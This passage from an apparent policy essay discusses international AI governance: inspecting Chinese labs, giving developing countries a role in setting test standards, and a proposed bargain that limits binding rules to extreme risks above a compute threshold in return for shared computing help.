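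Verification is an especially serious problem because China, one of the two dominant developers, would be outside any rules adopted only by democracies. Strict rules in every democracy would still reduce the danger from the companies they covered, but they wouldn't let anyone inspect a Chinese laboratory. Ryan points out that the nuclear age produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty and an inspection system for rivals as well as allies. He acknowledges that inspections can be very hard to negotiate. In 2001, the United States rejected a draft protocol for verifying the ban on biological weapons that had taken a decade of work. He takes this difficulty as a reason to start early.

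A defender of the coalition could fairly reply that a few like-minded countries can agree sooner, and that giving a dictator a seat gives his people no voice. But his people are in as much danger as anyone else, and an inspection his government accepted would protect them even if they had never voted for him. The coalition also leaves out many people who live in democracies without frontier developers. Ryan complains that Amodei's essay mentions the developing world only as a recipient of benefits, although weak health systems and poor cyber defences make many developing countries especially vulnerable. He wants the most exposed countries to have a central part in setting test standards.

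Stauffacher proposes a bargain that might persuade more countries to join. Binding rules would apply only to extreme risks, such as loss of control and biological misuse, and only to systems that showed exceptional capabilities and took at least about 10^26 to 10^27 computing operations to train. In return, countries without such systems would get help with computing power and open models that they could adapt. Because the bargain combines rules that protect outsiders with rules that share benefits, even a realist host might accept it if it valued the other countries' cooperation enough. The Non-Proliferation Treaty included a similar promise to share peaceful nuclear technology, and many poorer countries think the nuclear powers never fully kept it. Stauffacher therefore wants the help to be funded and to arrive early, since a country that has already agreed to the restrictions has less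 to bargain with if the help never comes.
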